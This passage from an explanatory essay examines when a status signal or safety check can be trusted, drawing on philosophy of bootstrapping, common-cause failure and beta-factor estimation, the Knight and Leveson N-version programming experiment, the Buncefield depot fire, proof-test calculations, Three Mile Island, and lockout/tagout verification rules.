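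This makes it easier to see how some bootstrapping could be legitimate. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that Weisberg goes too far in rejecting a whole type of reasoning, and that fairly modest restrictions, drawn from an older debate in the philosophy of science, are enough to stop Roxanne. Melchior (2020), in *The persuasiveness puzzle about bootstrapping*, places them among the philosophers who think her method fails because it could only support the gauge's reliability. On that view, where the data come from matters less than whether they could have counted against the source. The readings from the long drive could have done so, unlike a tally of matches.

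### The regress of checks

All this advice relies on something outside the signal, and an old objection is that the outside source needs checking too. Roxanne can compare the marks on the dipstick with a measuring jug in case they are wrong, but then she has to trust the jug, and at every stage she has to trust her eyes. If every source needs a check, and every check is another source, the checking never ends. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid applied the point to reason, saying that using an argument to prove that arguments can be trusted is like settling whether a man is honest by asking him.

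One reply is that some sources deserve trust by default. Crispin Wright holds that people are entitled to accept without evidence that basic faculties such as perception are reliable. James Pryor holds that when someone seems to see a hand, the experience itself gives some justification for believing the hand is there, even without a prior case for trusting sight. Barnett would say that a person's own faculties can justify beliefs from the start, but external sources such as witnesses and instruments can't.

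These views stop the regress by accepting that some trust rests on no evidence. They give little support for trusting a panel light on its own signal, because a light is not among the things they allow us to trust without evidence. On Titelbaum's reading, Wright would also want evidence before trusting the gauge.

Melchior offers a reason why the two cases feel so different. Children form beliefs about the world in their first year, but on the established view they can't think about their own senses as sources of information until they are about four. By then they have many beliefs that came through those senses, and they use them to conclude that the senses work, so in a way everyone has bootstrapped. Michael Bergmann, whose work Melchior discusses, argues that this is harmful when someone doubts the source or ought to doubt it, and harmless otherwise. A person who asks whether a warning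 light works has already begun to doubt it, so by this standard it would be harmful to rely on the light's own record to show that it works.

Melchior also distinguishes knowing from checking. Checking requires a method that would give a different result if the facts were different, and he argues that knowledge doesn't always require this. So even if Van Cleve is right that Roxanne can come to know her gauge is reliable, she still hasn't checked that it is.

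Another reply is that several uncertain sources can support each other without any of them being verified first. Suppose Roxanne doesn't know whether to trust the gauge or the dipstick. Each is equally likely to be accurate or to give one of five readings at random, and whether one is accurate doesn't affect the other. The chance that both are accurate starts at 25 per cent. It rises to 62.5 per cent if they agree once, and to about 98 per cent if they agree on three occasions.

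This reply assumes that two broken instruments would rarely give the same wrong answer, which is the only reason their agreement counts for so much. If one fault could push both to "full", their agreement on "full" would do nothing to rule out that fault. Mutual support also cannot show that every source is reliable. Some philosophers argue that the coherence of what people see is best explained by their eyes working properly, but Barnett doubts that the argument extends to memory, since a person can tell that past memories fitted together only by remembering them.

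A person making a practical decision can also stop partway through the regress by applying the last section's rule to each check in turn. In the example with a $1 million loss and a $50 check that catches nine faults in ten, the first check saves $909 on average. If it finds nothing, a second check of the same quality saves about $91. If that finds nothing either, a third saves about $9, which is less than it costs, so it makes sense to stop after two. With $1 billion at stake, it makes sense to stop after five.

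Stopping for this reason is justified only by the judgement that more checking is not worthwhile, which does not prove that the signal is reliable. A sceptic can still ask how anyone knows that a check catches nine faults in ten. The calculation also depends on each new check catching nine in ten of the faults that all the earlier ones missed. Looking at the same gauge again takes little effort, but it catches none of those faults.

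## What makes a check independent

Reading the same fuel gauge twice does not check the gauge, because whatever made the first reading wrong makes the second one wrong too. A different instrument may share some of the gauge's faults but not others, so independence is a matter of degree. We can measure it by how likely the check is to be wrong when the signal is wrong.

Suppose that a signal and a check each miss 10 per cent of unsafe states. If their misses are unrelated, the check misses a tenth of the states that the signal misses, so 1 unsafe state in 100 gets past both. Now suppose that half of the signal's misses come from a fault that also defeats the check. The check misses all of that half and, by coincidence, a tenth of the other half, which makes 55 per cent of the signal's misses. As a result, 5.5 per cent of unsafe states, or about 1 in 18, get past both.

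| Share of the signal's misses that also defeat the check | Chance that the check is wrong when the signal is | Unsafe states that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 10% | 19% | 1 in 53 |
| 50% | 55% | 1 in 18 |
| All | 100% | 1 in 10 |

A check that shares half of the signal's misses is still useful. In the earlier example with a $1 million loss and a $50 check, the average saving would fall from $909 to about $455, still well above the cost of the check. The danger is trusting the pair too much. If the state is unsafe 1 per cent of the time, the risk that it is unsafe despite two all-clears is about 1 in 9,900 when the misses are unrelated, but about 1 in 1,800 when half of the signal's misses are shared.

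Improving the check does little to help if it keeps the weakness it shares with the signal. Even if the check caught every unsafe state except half of those the signal misses, the pair would still miss 1 unsafe state in 20. Adding more instruments with the same weakness would not lower that rate. A crude check that misses 40 per cent of unsafe states, for reasons unrelated to the signal's, would do better, because it and the signal would both miss only 1 in 25.

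The most useful check is best at detecting the faults that the status signal is most likely to miss. At Three Mile Island, a sensor on the valve stem would have caught the kind of fault that the light missed. The water level in the pressurizer was a poor check because the leak itself made the level rise, so the reading looked most reassuring while coolant was escaping. Two readings that share no parts can therefore still mislead people together if the dangerous condition distorts one of them.

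### Redundancy, diversity and separate organisations

*Redundancy* means using more than one device for the same job, such as two identical lamps on a panel. It protects against faults that affect one device at a time, such as a burnt-out bulb. But if both lamps take their signal from the command to the valve, both will mislead the operators when the valve sticks.

*Diversity* means doing the same job in different ways. It protects against a fault in one design, provided the designs differ where the fault lies. A lamp and a computer log look different, but if both record the command, both will be wrong if the equipment doesn't carry it out. Diversity can also cause mistakes. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) points out that technicians who look after many kinds of device get less practice with each one.

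*Organisational separation* means giving the check to a different person or firm. It helps when the error comes from one team's habits or from pressure to report good news. It doesn't help when both teams work from the same wrong drawing, or when the task itself leads competent people into the same mistake.

### The beta factor

A *common-cause failure* is a single fault that defeats two or more safeguards or checks at once. Engineers usually model it with the *beta factor*, β, which is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. If a component fails at rate λ, the model splits this into (1 − β)λ for independent failures and βλ for shared ones.

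Suppose two gas detectors monitor the same room and each is out of action 1 per cent of the time. If their faults were unrelated, both would be out of action 1/10,000 of the time. If shared faults caused 5 per cent of each detector's downtime (a β of 5 per cent), the figure would be about 1/1,700, and with a β of 15 per cent it would be about 1/640. At 15 per cent, shared faults would account for about 95 per cent of the time when neither detector works.

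One way to estimate β is with a checklist, such as the 37 questions in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. The total score gives a β of between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and for equipment such as valves. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, object that the standard doesn't explain where the scores come from, which makes it hard to add questions. Their version adds 33. The enlarged list covers, for example, whether different people maintain each channel at different times, and whether the sensors rely on different physical principles. They also let the maximum β depend on the organisation's safety culture, from 10 per cent where it is strong to 30 per cent where it is poor. The current edition of the standard dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards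 Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the next.

The other way to estimate β is to count failures. Hauge and colleagues, most of them at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They looked for similar components that had failed from the same root cause at about the same time, and counted only dangerous faults that no automatic test had revealed. They suggested values of β from 11 per cent for pressure safety valves to 20 per cent for fire dampers. The industry's data handbook had given 5 to 7 per cent, so earlier calculations probably overstated the reliability of backup equipment.

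β is hard to estimate even with good records. In the same data, 54 level transmitters failed, 13 of them in three shared events that disabled nine, two and two. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24 per cent, but Hauge and colleagues consider this too high as a general figure because the transmitters that failed together did not necessarily belong to the same safety function. Treating each event as if it had disabled only two transmitters gives 13 per cent. A third method, based on how many transmitters each event could have disabled, gives 18 per cent, but Hauge and colleagues had to assume those numbers.

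These figures also describe groups of similar components. An engineer judging how independent a thermometer on a drain pipe is of a light on a panel will rarely have such figures, and has to reason from what the two have in common.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Shared mistakes matter even more in software, because programs don't wear out and every copy contains the same errors. Running two copies therefore gives no protection against a design fault. *N-version programming* tries to solve this by having several people or teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote on the outputs. The method relies on separately written programs rarely failing on the same input.

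In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all used the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

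The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 or so expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

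Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, accounted for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Every fault found in more than one program affected programs from both universities, so separating the programmers had not prevented these shared faults.

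Taking a majority vote of three programs still made failures about 18 times rarer. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, give an average failure rate of about 1 in 1,400 for a single program and 1 in 25,000 for three programs with a majority vote. But the individual rates imply that three independent programs would have failed only about once in 900,000 inputs. Anyone assuming independence would have underestimated the voting system's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

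Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students disputed the result. They called the programming casual, the acceptance tests inadequate and the problem too small to allow much variety. They also cited their own experiment at UCLA, in which six teams used six programming languages. Among 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA study had counted identical faults rather than cases where programs failed on the same input. Two programs with different mistakes in different parts can still fail on the same awkward input. Knight and Leveson also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification dictated so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ.

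The critics were right that student programs of a few hundred lines are a limited guide to industrial software, and Knight and Leveson had said themselves that the result might not extend to other programs. But no controlled experiment had shown that a stricter process would make failures independent, and the best evidence suggested that it would not. A NASA team reported on 20 programs written at four universities in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt and colleagues, 1989). According to the reply, those programs did not fail independently either, although the team used a method close to the UCLA one and included one of the critics, John Kelly. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in the original 27 programs and concluded that minor changes in how people develop software would do little to reduce shared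 failures.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible test could show that separately written versions of a program fail independently at the extremely low failure rates the most critical systems need. Whether versions fail independently has become a practical question again because language models have made extra versions much cheaper to write, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports. A similar question arises when one language model judges another's work.

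### The Buncefield fire

The Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, had a gauge and a separate switch to prevent its fuel tanks from overflowing. The two devices worked by different mechanisms, but both failed on the same night in December 2005. *Buncefield*, an account by the site's regulators, the Competent Authority, explains how this happened.

Petrol began to flow into Tank 912 from a pipeline at 6.50 p.m. on Saturday 10 December. A gauge measured the level and sent it to a screen in the control room. At 3.05 the next morning the gauge stuck, and the screen kept showing the same level while the tank filled. Three alarms should have warned the supervisor of the rising level, but none sounded because all three used the gauge's reading. The supervisors relied on these alarms to control filling, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows on the only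 screen.

The switch was set above all three alarms. When the tank's floating lid reached the switch, the lid was supposed to lift a weight, which would sound another alarm and automatically close the valves on the incoming pipelines, but the switch didn't respond. At 5.37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof, and a cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed it and alerted the staff. At 6.01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which also started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by then. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed no one, and the fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and lasted five days.

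The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. The contractor never properly identified the cause. None of the failures appeared in the electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how frequent they were.

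The switch had failed for a different reason. Raising its test lever set off the alarm as if the tank were full, and the lever then had to return to the horizontal. The lever could also move below the horizontal, because the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, sold the same switch for detecting low levels. On a high-level switch, that lower position disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in place. TAV had not explained this, and Motherwell's staff, who installed the switch in July 2004, seem to have thought the padlock was only there to stop tampering, and left it off. After each test, the lever was therefore either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

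The gauge and the switch depended on the same contractor and site management. The contractor maintained the gauge and supplied and installed the switch, without understanding what was wrong with either. The site management oversaw both and had no effective way of recording their faults. An engineer looking at a diagram of the tank could still reasonably have called the two devices independent, because they had different mechanisms and ways of detecting the level, and no single physical fault stopped both.

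The gauge and the switch were also linked through the people who relied on them. According to the Competent Authority, the site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable. One supervisor had asked for a back-up switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable. If the gauge sticks once a week and the switch works 99 times in 100, a sticking goes uncaught about once every two years, rather than every week as it would with the switch disabled.

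Some information didn't depend on either device, but it didn't reach the control room. Supervisors sometimes used a small alarm clock to remind them that a tank was nearly full, but this works only if they know how fast the fuel is arriving. They had no access to the monitoring system for this pipeline, and they didn't know that the flow had risen from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. The gauging system could also compare a tank's expected movement with its measured movement and raise an alarm if they differed. The European Commission Joint Research Centre reports that this function was apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912. The comparison could have revealed that the gauge was stuck, like Roxanne's knowledge that she had driven 300 miles.

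Five companies, including Motherwell and TAV, were convicted after the fire, and HSE's *Buncefield response* puts the combined fines and costs at almost £10 million.

### What checks commonly share

The accidents and field records suggest what to look for before treating a signal and a check as independent. The hydraulic power, data sheet and loose wire examples come from Hauge and colleagues.

| What they share | How one fault can defeat both | Example |
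|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Both start from the same wrong reading | All three level alarms on Tank 912 used the gauge |
| Power | A weak or lost supply affects both | Emergency valves on one hydraulic unit closed too slowly during a fire, probably because of air left in the lines |
| Software | Both contain the same mistake | Four programs compared cosines instead of angles |
| Reference data | Both rely on the same wrong value | Two level transmitters gave wrong readings because of wrong values in their data sheet |
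| Maintenance crew | The same people make the same mistake on both | Two neighbouring flame detectors had loose wires, probably after maintenance |
| The assumption that the system is working | People neglect each device because they trust the other | The gauge and the switch at Buncefield |

Sharing something on this list is not a fault in itself. Hauge and colleagues distinguish the *root cause* of a failure, such as a wrong calibration, from the *coupling factor* that spreads it, such as one technician calibrating every transmitter on a tank. Engineers can prevent a common-cause failure by removing either one. On an offshore platform, they can't stop the sea spray that damages detectors, but they can shelter the detectors or put them in different places.

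Using separate hardware or crews does not remove the assumption that the system is working. It can even strengthen that assumption, because each team has more reason to think that someone else is guarding against the danger. Someone therefore needs to see the fault records of both the signal and the check. The Competent Authority concluded that a thorough defect log at Buncefield, properly examined by senior managers, would have shown how vulnerable the whole system was.

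## Hidden faults, self-tests and proof tests

The supervisors at Buncefield noticed when the level gauge stuck because they used it every day. The high-level switch was needed only when a tank was about to overflow, so a disabled switch looked just like a working one. Much safety equipment has this weakness. An emergency pump or shutdown valve may stand idle for years, so a fault that appears in the first week can stay hidden until an emergency.

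At the Shearon Harris nuclear plant in North Carolina, a relief valve failure disabled the whole system that pumps emergency cooling water into the reactor at high pressure, and nobody detected it. According to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the reactor would have received too little emergency coolant after a small or medium-sized pipe break.

Engineers look for hidden faults with self-tests and proof tests. A device runs a *self-test* on itself, usually automatically, and the result often controls the status light. A green light on idle equipment may therefore mean only that the latest self-test found nothing. A *proof test* is a periodic test by people or separate equipment, meant to find faults that self-tests miss.

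### How the standards classify failures

The usual terms come from two International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards. IEC 61508 contains the beta-factor checklist, and IEC 61511 covers refineries, chemical plants and other process industries. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508, which will replace the 2010 edition, closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). According to IEC, Part 2 of the new edition adds requirements on self-tests and common-cause failures. IEC's catalogue still lists the 2016 version of IEC 61511 Part 1, with its 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026).

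Both standards separate failures that make a safety system act needlessly from failures that would stop it from acting when needed. They then divide the dangerous failures by whether a self-test reveals them. For a valve that should shut off fuel in an emergency, the types look like this:

| Type of failure | Example | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The valve closes for no reason | Everyone, at once |
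| Dangerous detected | The controller freezes, and a self-test raises an alarm | The operators, soon afterwards |
| Dangerous undetected | Rust holds the valve open, and the panel looks normal | The people doing the next proof test, or nobody until the emergency |

*Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that self-tests find. If it is 80 per cent, the panel looks normal during the other 20 per cent of dangerous failures, which is the self-test's false all-clear rate. *Proof-test coverage* is the share of the failures missed by self-tests that the proof test finds. *Proof Testing* (Green and Bell, 2017) quotes the IEC 61511 definition, which also gives the purpose of a proof test as allowing a repair that makes the system as good as new, or as close to that as practical.

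### Calculating the chance of failure

A *demand* is an event that requires the protection to act. Engineers rate idle protection by its *average probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it will fail to work if a demand comes at a random moment. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that the standard treats this probability as the average share of time the protection is unavailable.

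To derive the basic formula, let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour and *T* the number of hours between proof tests. Suppose that λ is constant and that each proof test finds every hidden fault.

1. Just after a test, the probability of a hidden fault is zero.
2. After *t* hours, it is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is very close to λ*t* while λ*t* is below about 0.1.
3. The probability therefore climbs in an almost straight line to λ*T*, and the next test returns it to zero.
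4. The average height of that line is half its maximum, so the average probability of failure on demand is about λ × *T* ÷ 2.

A fault is as likely to appear early in the interval as late, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

IEC 61508 defines four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs. For protection that is needed about once a year or less, the average probability that it fails when needed must be below 0.1 for SIL 1, 0.01 for SIL 2, 0.001 for SIL 3 and 0.0001 for SIL 4.

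A shutdown system might have a dangerous failure rate of 0.00001 per hour, or about one failure in 11 years. If its self-tests find 80 per cent of these failures, the hidden failure rate is 0.000002 per hour. With a perfect proof test every year (8,760 hours), the average probability of failure on demand is 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.009, which meets SIL 2.

If the self-tests really find only 60 per cent, the hidden failure rate doubles and so does the result, to about 0.018. The system then meets only SIL 1.

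An error in the proof-test coverage has a similar effect. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021) gives a formula that treats the faults a proof test finds separately from those it misses. The faults it finds can stay hidden until the next test, whereas the faults it misses can stay until the end of the system's life. With 90 per cent proof-test coverage and a ten-year life, the average is

(0.9 × 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2) + (0.1 × 0.000002 × 87,600 ÷ 2) = 0.0079 + 0.0088

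which comes to about 0.017, or SIL 1 again. The tenth of hidden faults that the test misses adds more to the total than the nine tenths that it finds, because each missed fault can last for years.

| Self-test coverage | Proof-test coverage | Average probability of failure on demand | Average time out of action each year | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 0.009 | 3.2 days | 2 |
| 60% | 100% | 0.018 | 6.4 days | 1 |
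| 80% | 90% | 0.017 | 6.1 days | 1 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.033 | 12.2 days | 1 |

The panel would look the same in all four cases. The original design also has little margin, dropping to SIL 1 if self-test coverage falls below about 77 per cent or if proof-test coverage over the ten years falls below about 98 per cent.

The average does not show how much the chance that a hidden fault has disabled the system rises between proof tests. In the original design, one month after a proof test, that chance is about 1 in 685. Just before the next test, it is about 1 in 57. The light is green both times, but it is much weaker evidence that the system works when the next test is due. The date of the last proof test therefore gives an operator important information that the light does not.

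All these figures also assume that someone repairs detected faults quickly. In the original design, self-tests detect 0.000008 failures per hour. If the plant keeps running for 30 days while each fault waits for repair, the protection is out of action for a further 0.6 per cent of the time. This raises the total to about 0.015, which is SIL 1, even though every self-test worked.

### Faults that the proof test also misses

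More frequent proof testing makes up for weak self-tests, but not for a proof test that misses faults. If the self-tests find only 60 per cent of dangerous failures, a perfect proof test every six months brings the average probability of failure on demand back to 0.009. If the proof test finds only 90 per cent of hidden faults, even testing every three months leaves the average at about 0.011, still in SIL 1. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* quotes the clause in IEC 61511 that requires companies to set the test frequency from this kind of calculation, so a wrong coverage figure can also lead to too few tests.

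*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British safety regulator HSE, works through a case with made-up failure rates for a valve that must close in an emergency. The plant shuts down for a full test only every four years, which gives an average probability of failure on demand of 0.032. Between shutdowns, staff can move the valve part of the way. This partial test reveals a valve stuck open or a control solenoid that fails to vent, but not a valve that leaks when shut. Doing it every three months cuts the average probability to about 0.015, but doing it every hour would cut it only to 0.014, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults the partial test misses.

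Some of these testing gaps are hard to close. According to HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, testing an explosion-suppression canister would destroy it, and testing some other parts would expose workers to pressure or toxic material. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls the assumption that proof tests reveal every hidden failure overly optimistic for many applications, partly because deliberately upsetting a process to test its protection may be impractical or dangerous.

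Other gaps come from easier tests replacing harder ones. Green and Bell mention tests that don't cover blockages in the narrow pipes leading to a sensor, and tests that don't show whether a valve closes fully. A technician who feeds a false high-pressure signal into the electronics and sees the valve start to move has tested the middle of the chain, but not the pipes at one end or the valve's full closure at the other.

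Even a full movement may not show that a device works correctly. NRC staff found that most of the relief and safety valves in three groups they studied opened at pressures more than 1 per cent away from the correct setting, and many at pressures more than 3 per cent away. A test that checked only whether each valve opened would have missed this. Green and Bell therefore want proof-test procedures to state the activation point, the tolerance and the expected response time. They also want technicians to calibrate the test instruments and recheck any plant equipment tested with an instrument that later proves faulty.

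Proof tests can provide evidence about self-test coverage, because any dangerous fault they find while the panel looks normal is one that the self-tests missed. One copy of the example system would have a hidden fault about every 57 years with 80 per cent coverage and every 29 years with 60 per cent, so a plant with one copy would need decades to tell the two coverage levels apart. With 750 copies, annual proof tests would find about 13 hidden faults a year at 80 per cent coverage and 26 at 60 per cent. To find faults that the proof test itself misses, engineers need a more thorough inspection, an overhaul or the record of real demands.

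The formula also covers only random hardware faults. IEC 61508 classes all software failures as *systematic*, meaning that the same input produces the same failure every time. A proof test that never uses that input never finds the fault. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that statistics can still apply to software, contrary to a common inference, because the inputs can arrive at random. Even so, repairing hardware to as-new condition doesn't correct a design mistake.

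A calculated SIL can thus give false assurance too. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need For Change* (1979), criticised a similar habit in the nuclear industry: "The satisfaction of regulatory requirements is equated with safety."

### Making the signal follow the state

Better design can reduce reliance on tests. *Fail-safe* equipment goes to a safe condition when it loses power or its control signal. For example, electric power may hold a fuel valve open against a spring, so that a cut wire or blown fuse lets the spring close it. A fault that would have disabled the protection unnoticed now stops the fuel, which makes the fault noticeable. If fail-safe design turned half of the dangerous failures in the worked example into safe ones, the average probability of failure on demand would fall from 0.009 to 0.004 with no improvement in testing.

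The same principle applies to the status light. If the all-clear lamp needs current through the whole monitoring circuit to stay lit, a broken wire or dead bulb turns it off. The same faults would stop a lamp that lights only as a warning from coming on.

Fail-safe design has limits. A spring may not be strong enough to move a rusted valve, and the relief valve at Three Mile Island stayed open even though its power had gone off as intended. Some protective equipment cannot fail safe when it loses power, such as an electric pump that supplies emergency cooling. Green and Bell include loss of the signal and of supporting supplies among the conditions that a proof test should simulate, so that the fail-safe action is tested and not just assumed to work.

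Relays need a different precaution, which is to link their contacts mechanically. A relay is a switch operated by an electromagnet, often with several pairs of contacts. One pair might carry power to a motor while another lights a lamp when the motor is off. In an ordinary relay, heat from the current can weld the motor contacts together while the lamp contacts still move, so the lamp lights although the motor has power. In a relay with mechanically linked contacts, a rigid part joins the two pairs. If the motor contacts weld shut, the lamp contacts cannot close, so the lamp stays off. The signal therefore depends on what the contacts did rather than on the command sent to the magnet, but it cannot detect power that reaches the motor by another route.

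For valves, the corresponding measure is direct indication. After the accident at Three Mile Island, item II.D.3 of the NRC's action plan called for all operating plants and licence applicants to have control-room indication of the position of relief and safety valves on the reactor's cooling circuit. The NRC clarified the item in NUREG-0737 and issued requirements.

Several kinds of sensor can meet such a requirement. *Position Indication Circuitry* describes limit switches and reed switches, which show only whether a valve is open or closed, and devices that track its movement. EPRI's *Acoustic Monitoring of Relief Valve Position* (1980) is an early study of detecting the noise of steam or water passing through a valve. Because the noise comes from the flow, an acoustic sensor indicates the protected state more directly than a stem sensor does. In principle, it could also detect a leak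 past a valve that looks closed.

Direct indication of a valve's position is not always easy or welcome. Nuclear Engineering International reports that some check valves, which let water through in one direction only, have no outside stem to track. Plants have used ultrasound to see inside them, but thick metal can interfere. In *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004), the BWR Owners' Group, which represents owners of American boiling-water reactors, argued to the NRC that the position-indication requirement should be relaxed.

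Direct indication also reveals little about whether idle protective equipment will move when needed. A stem sensor on an open shutdown valve correctly shows "open" whether the valve is healthy or rusted in place. The sensor becomes useful once the valve has been ordered to close. Before then, the only way to check that the valve can close is to move it.

### The case against more testing

Testing can itself leave people without protection. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that if equipment is unavailable during a proof test, the length of the test divided by the interval belongs in the calculation too. Suppose that each test of the original shutdown system takes eight hours and the plant keeps running without other protection:

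| Time between proof tests | Share of time with a hidden fault | Share of time under test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.0088 | 0.0009 | 0.0097 |
| About four months | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0057 |
| One month | 0.0007 | 0.0110 | 0.0117 |

Testing monthly instead of annually lowers the system here from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The best interval is about four months. It would be shorter if the test were quicker, or if the plant stopped or used substitute protection during the test.

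Testing can also damage equipment. IEC 61508 recognises failures caused by operating the equipment, whether in a proof test or on a real demand. Passing a test does not rule these out, because the next movement may damage the valve. Equipment that wears each time it moves may last longer if it is tested less often.

Testing can also cause needless shutdowns. Some tests require the plant to stop, and a mistake during testing or maintenance can stop it unexpectedly. A sudden stop interrupts production and means other protection systems may have to act. The Three Mile Island accident probably began when, as a crew was clearing a blocked pipe, water leaked through a faulty valve into a compressed-air system, closing other valves and stopping the feedwater pumps. The shutdown that followed was routine until the relief valve opened and failed to close.

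The worst outcome is a test that leaves the protection disabled, as the test lever at Buncefield did. Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests* includes taking the system out of service and putting it back among the steps of a proof test, and people can make mistakes at each step. If 1 test in 100 leaves the system disabled until the next test, the system is disabled for 1 per cent of the time on average. Testing more often would not change this average, because each period without protection would be shorter but there would be more of them. These periods alone would raise the original 0.009 to about 0.019.

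These objections apply more to careless or excessive testing than to testing itself. HSE's rule of thumb is that demands should be much rarer than even the least frequent proof tests, since otherwise a real emergency may reveal the fault before a test does. A separate check that someone has restored the system after each test is likely to cost far less than the test itself. Green and Bell recommend recording the equipment's condition before and after the work, and asking whether any failure came from someone isolating the device or disconnecting a wire.

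### The closed feedwater valves at Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island had a second valve problem on the morning of the accident, and this time the lights were correct. When the main feedwater pumps stopped, three emergency pumps started automatically to supply the steam generators. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noted that they were running. But a closed valve in each of the two emergency lines blocked the water.

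Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of them, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The pumps were running, which suggested that emergency feedwater was available, but the closed valves blocked the water from reaching the steam generators. The steam generators boiled dry after about a minute and 45 seconds.

Eight minutes into the accident, someone discovered that no water was reaching the steam generators, although accounts differ on who. The operator Craig Faust scanned the valve lights, first checking a pair of valves that open once the pumps reach full speed. Those were open. He then checked the "twelve-valves", which should always be open except during a particular test of the emergency pumps, and found both closed. When he opened them, water rushed into the generators.

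Staff had closed the twelve-valves for that test on 26 March, two days earlier. The commission's investigators could not establish why they were closed on the 28th, but thought three explanations most likely:

- Nobody reopened them after the test.
- Someone reopened them, and the control-room operators closed them by mistake at the very start of the accident.
- Someone reopened them, and another person later closed them by mistake from controls outside the control room.

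The investigators concluded that the eight-minute loss of emergency feedwater had no significant effect on the outcome, though it added to the operators' confusion as they tried to understand the main problem. By that finding, the closed valves were not a main cause of the damage. It has also not been established that a maintenance crew forgot to reopen them.

The explanations call for different precautions. If nobody reopened the valves after the test, a second person checking them then could have found the mistake two days before the accident. The action plan after the accident required procedures to verify that staff had carried out operating activities correctly (NRC item I.C.6). If someone closed the valves later from outside the control room, that check would have come too soon, but a regular look at the panel might have caught the problem. If the operators closed them in the first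 seconds of the accident, every earlier check would have correctly found them open.

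## Checking the state at the moment someone relies on it

A check made just before work starts leaves little time for the state to change, unlike one made days before an emergency. Mechanics reaching into a conveyor and electricians about to touch a bare conductor can make this kind of check. For them, the protected state means that no dangerous energy can reach the part they touch, and laws in several countries prohibit them from relying on a panel light to confirm this.

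### Isolate, lock, verify

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates this work. For machinery, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, which is section 1910.147 of the federal safety regulations, sets out six steps in a fixed order:

1. Find out what kinds of energy the machine uses and how to control them.
2. Shut the machine down.
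3. Operate every device needed to isolate it from its energy sources.
4. Put a lock or a warning tag on each of those devices.
5. Release or restrain any stored energy.
6. Before starting work, verify that the machine is isolated and has no energy left in it.

An isolating device in step 3 must be a mechanical device that physically stops energy from passing, such as a disconnect switch, a hand-operated circuit breaker or a valve in a pipe. The regulation explicitly excludes push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices. A stop button only sends a command. The relay that receives it may have welded contacts, or a fault in the control wiring may restart the machine.

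A worker who correctly reads zero volts at nine o'clock can still be shocked at ten past if a colleague has turned the switch back on. A lock on the switch prevents this. A tag is only a request to leave the switch alone, and the regulation requires employers to teach workers that tags "may evoke a false sense of security". Where stored energy could build up again, workers must keep checking until the job is finished or the danger has gone.

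In a letter to a safety consultant, OSHA (2012) says that verification starts with the worker checking that someone has opened and locked each isolation point. But the position of a switch handle doesn't prove that the switch has cut the power. In most cases, according to the letter, only a test instrument or a deliberate attempt to start the machine can show whether the earlier steps worked.

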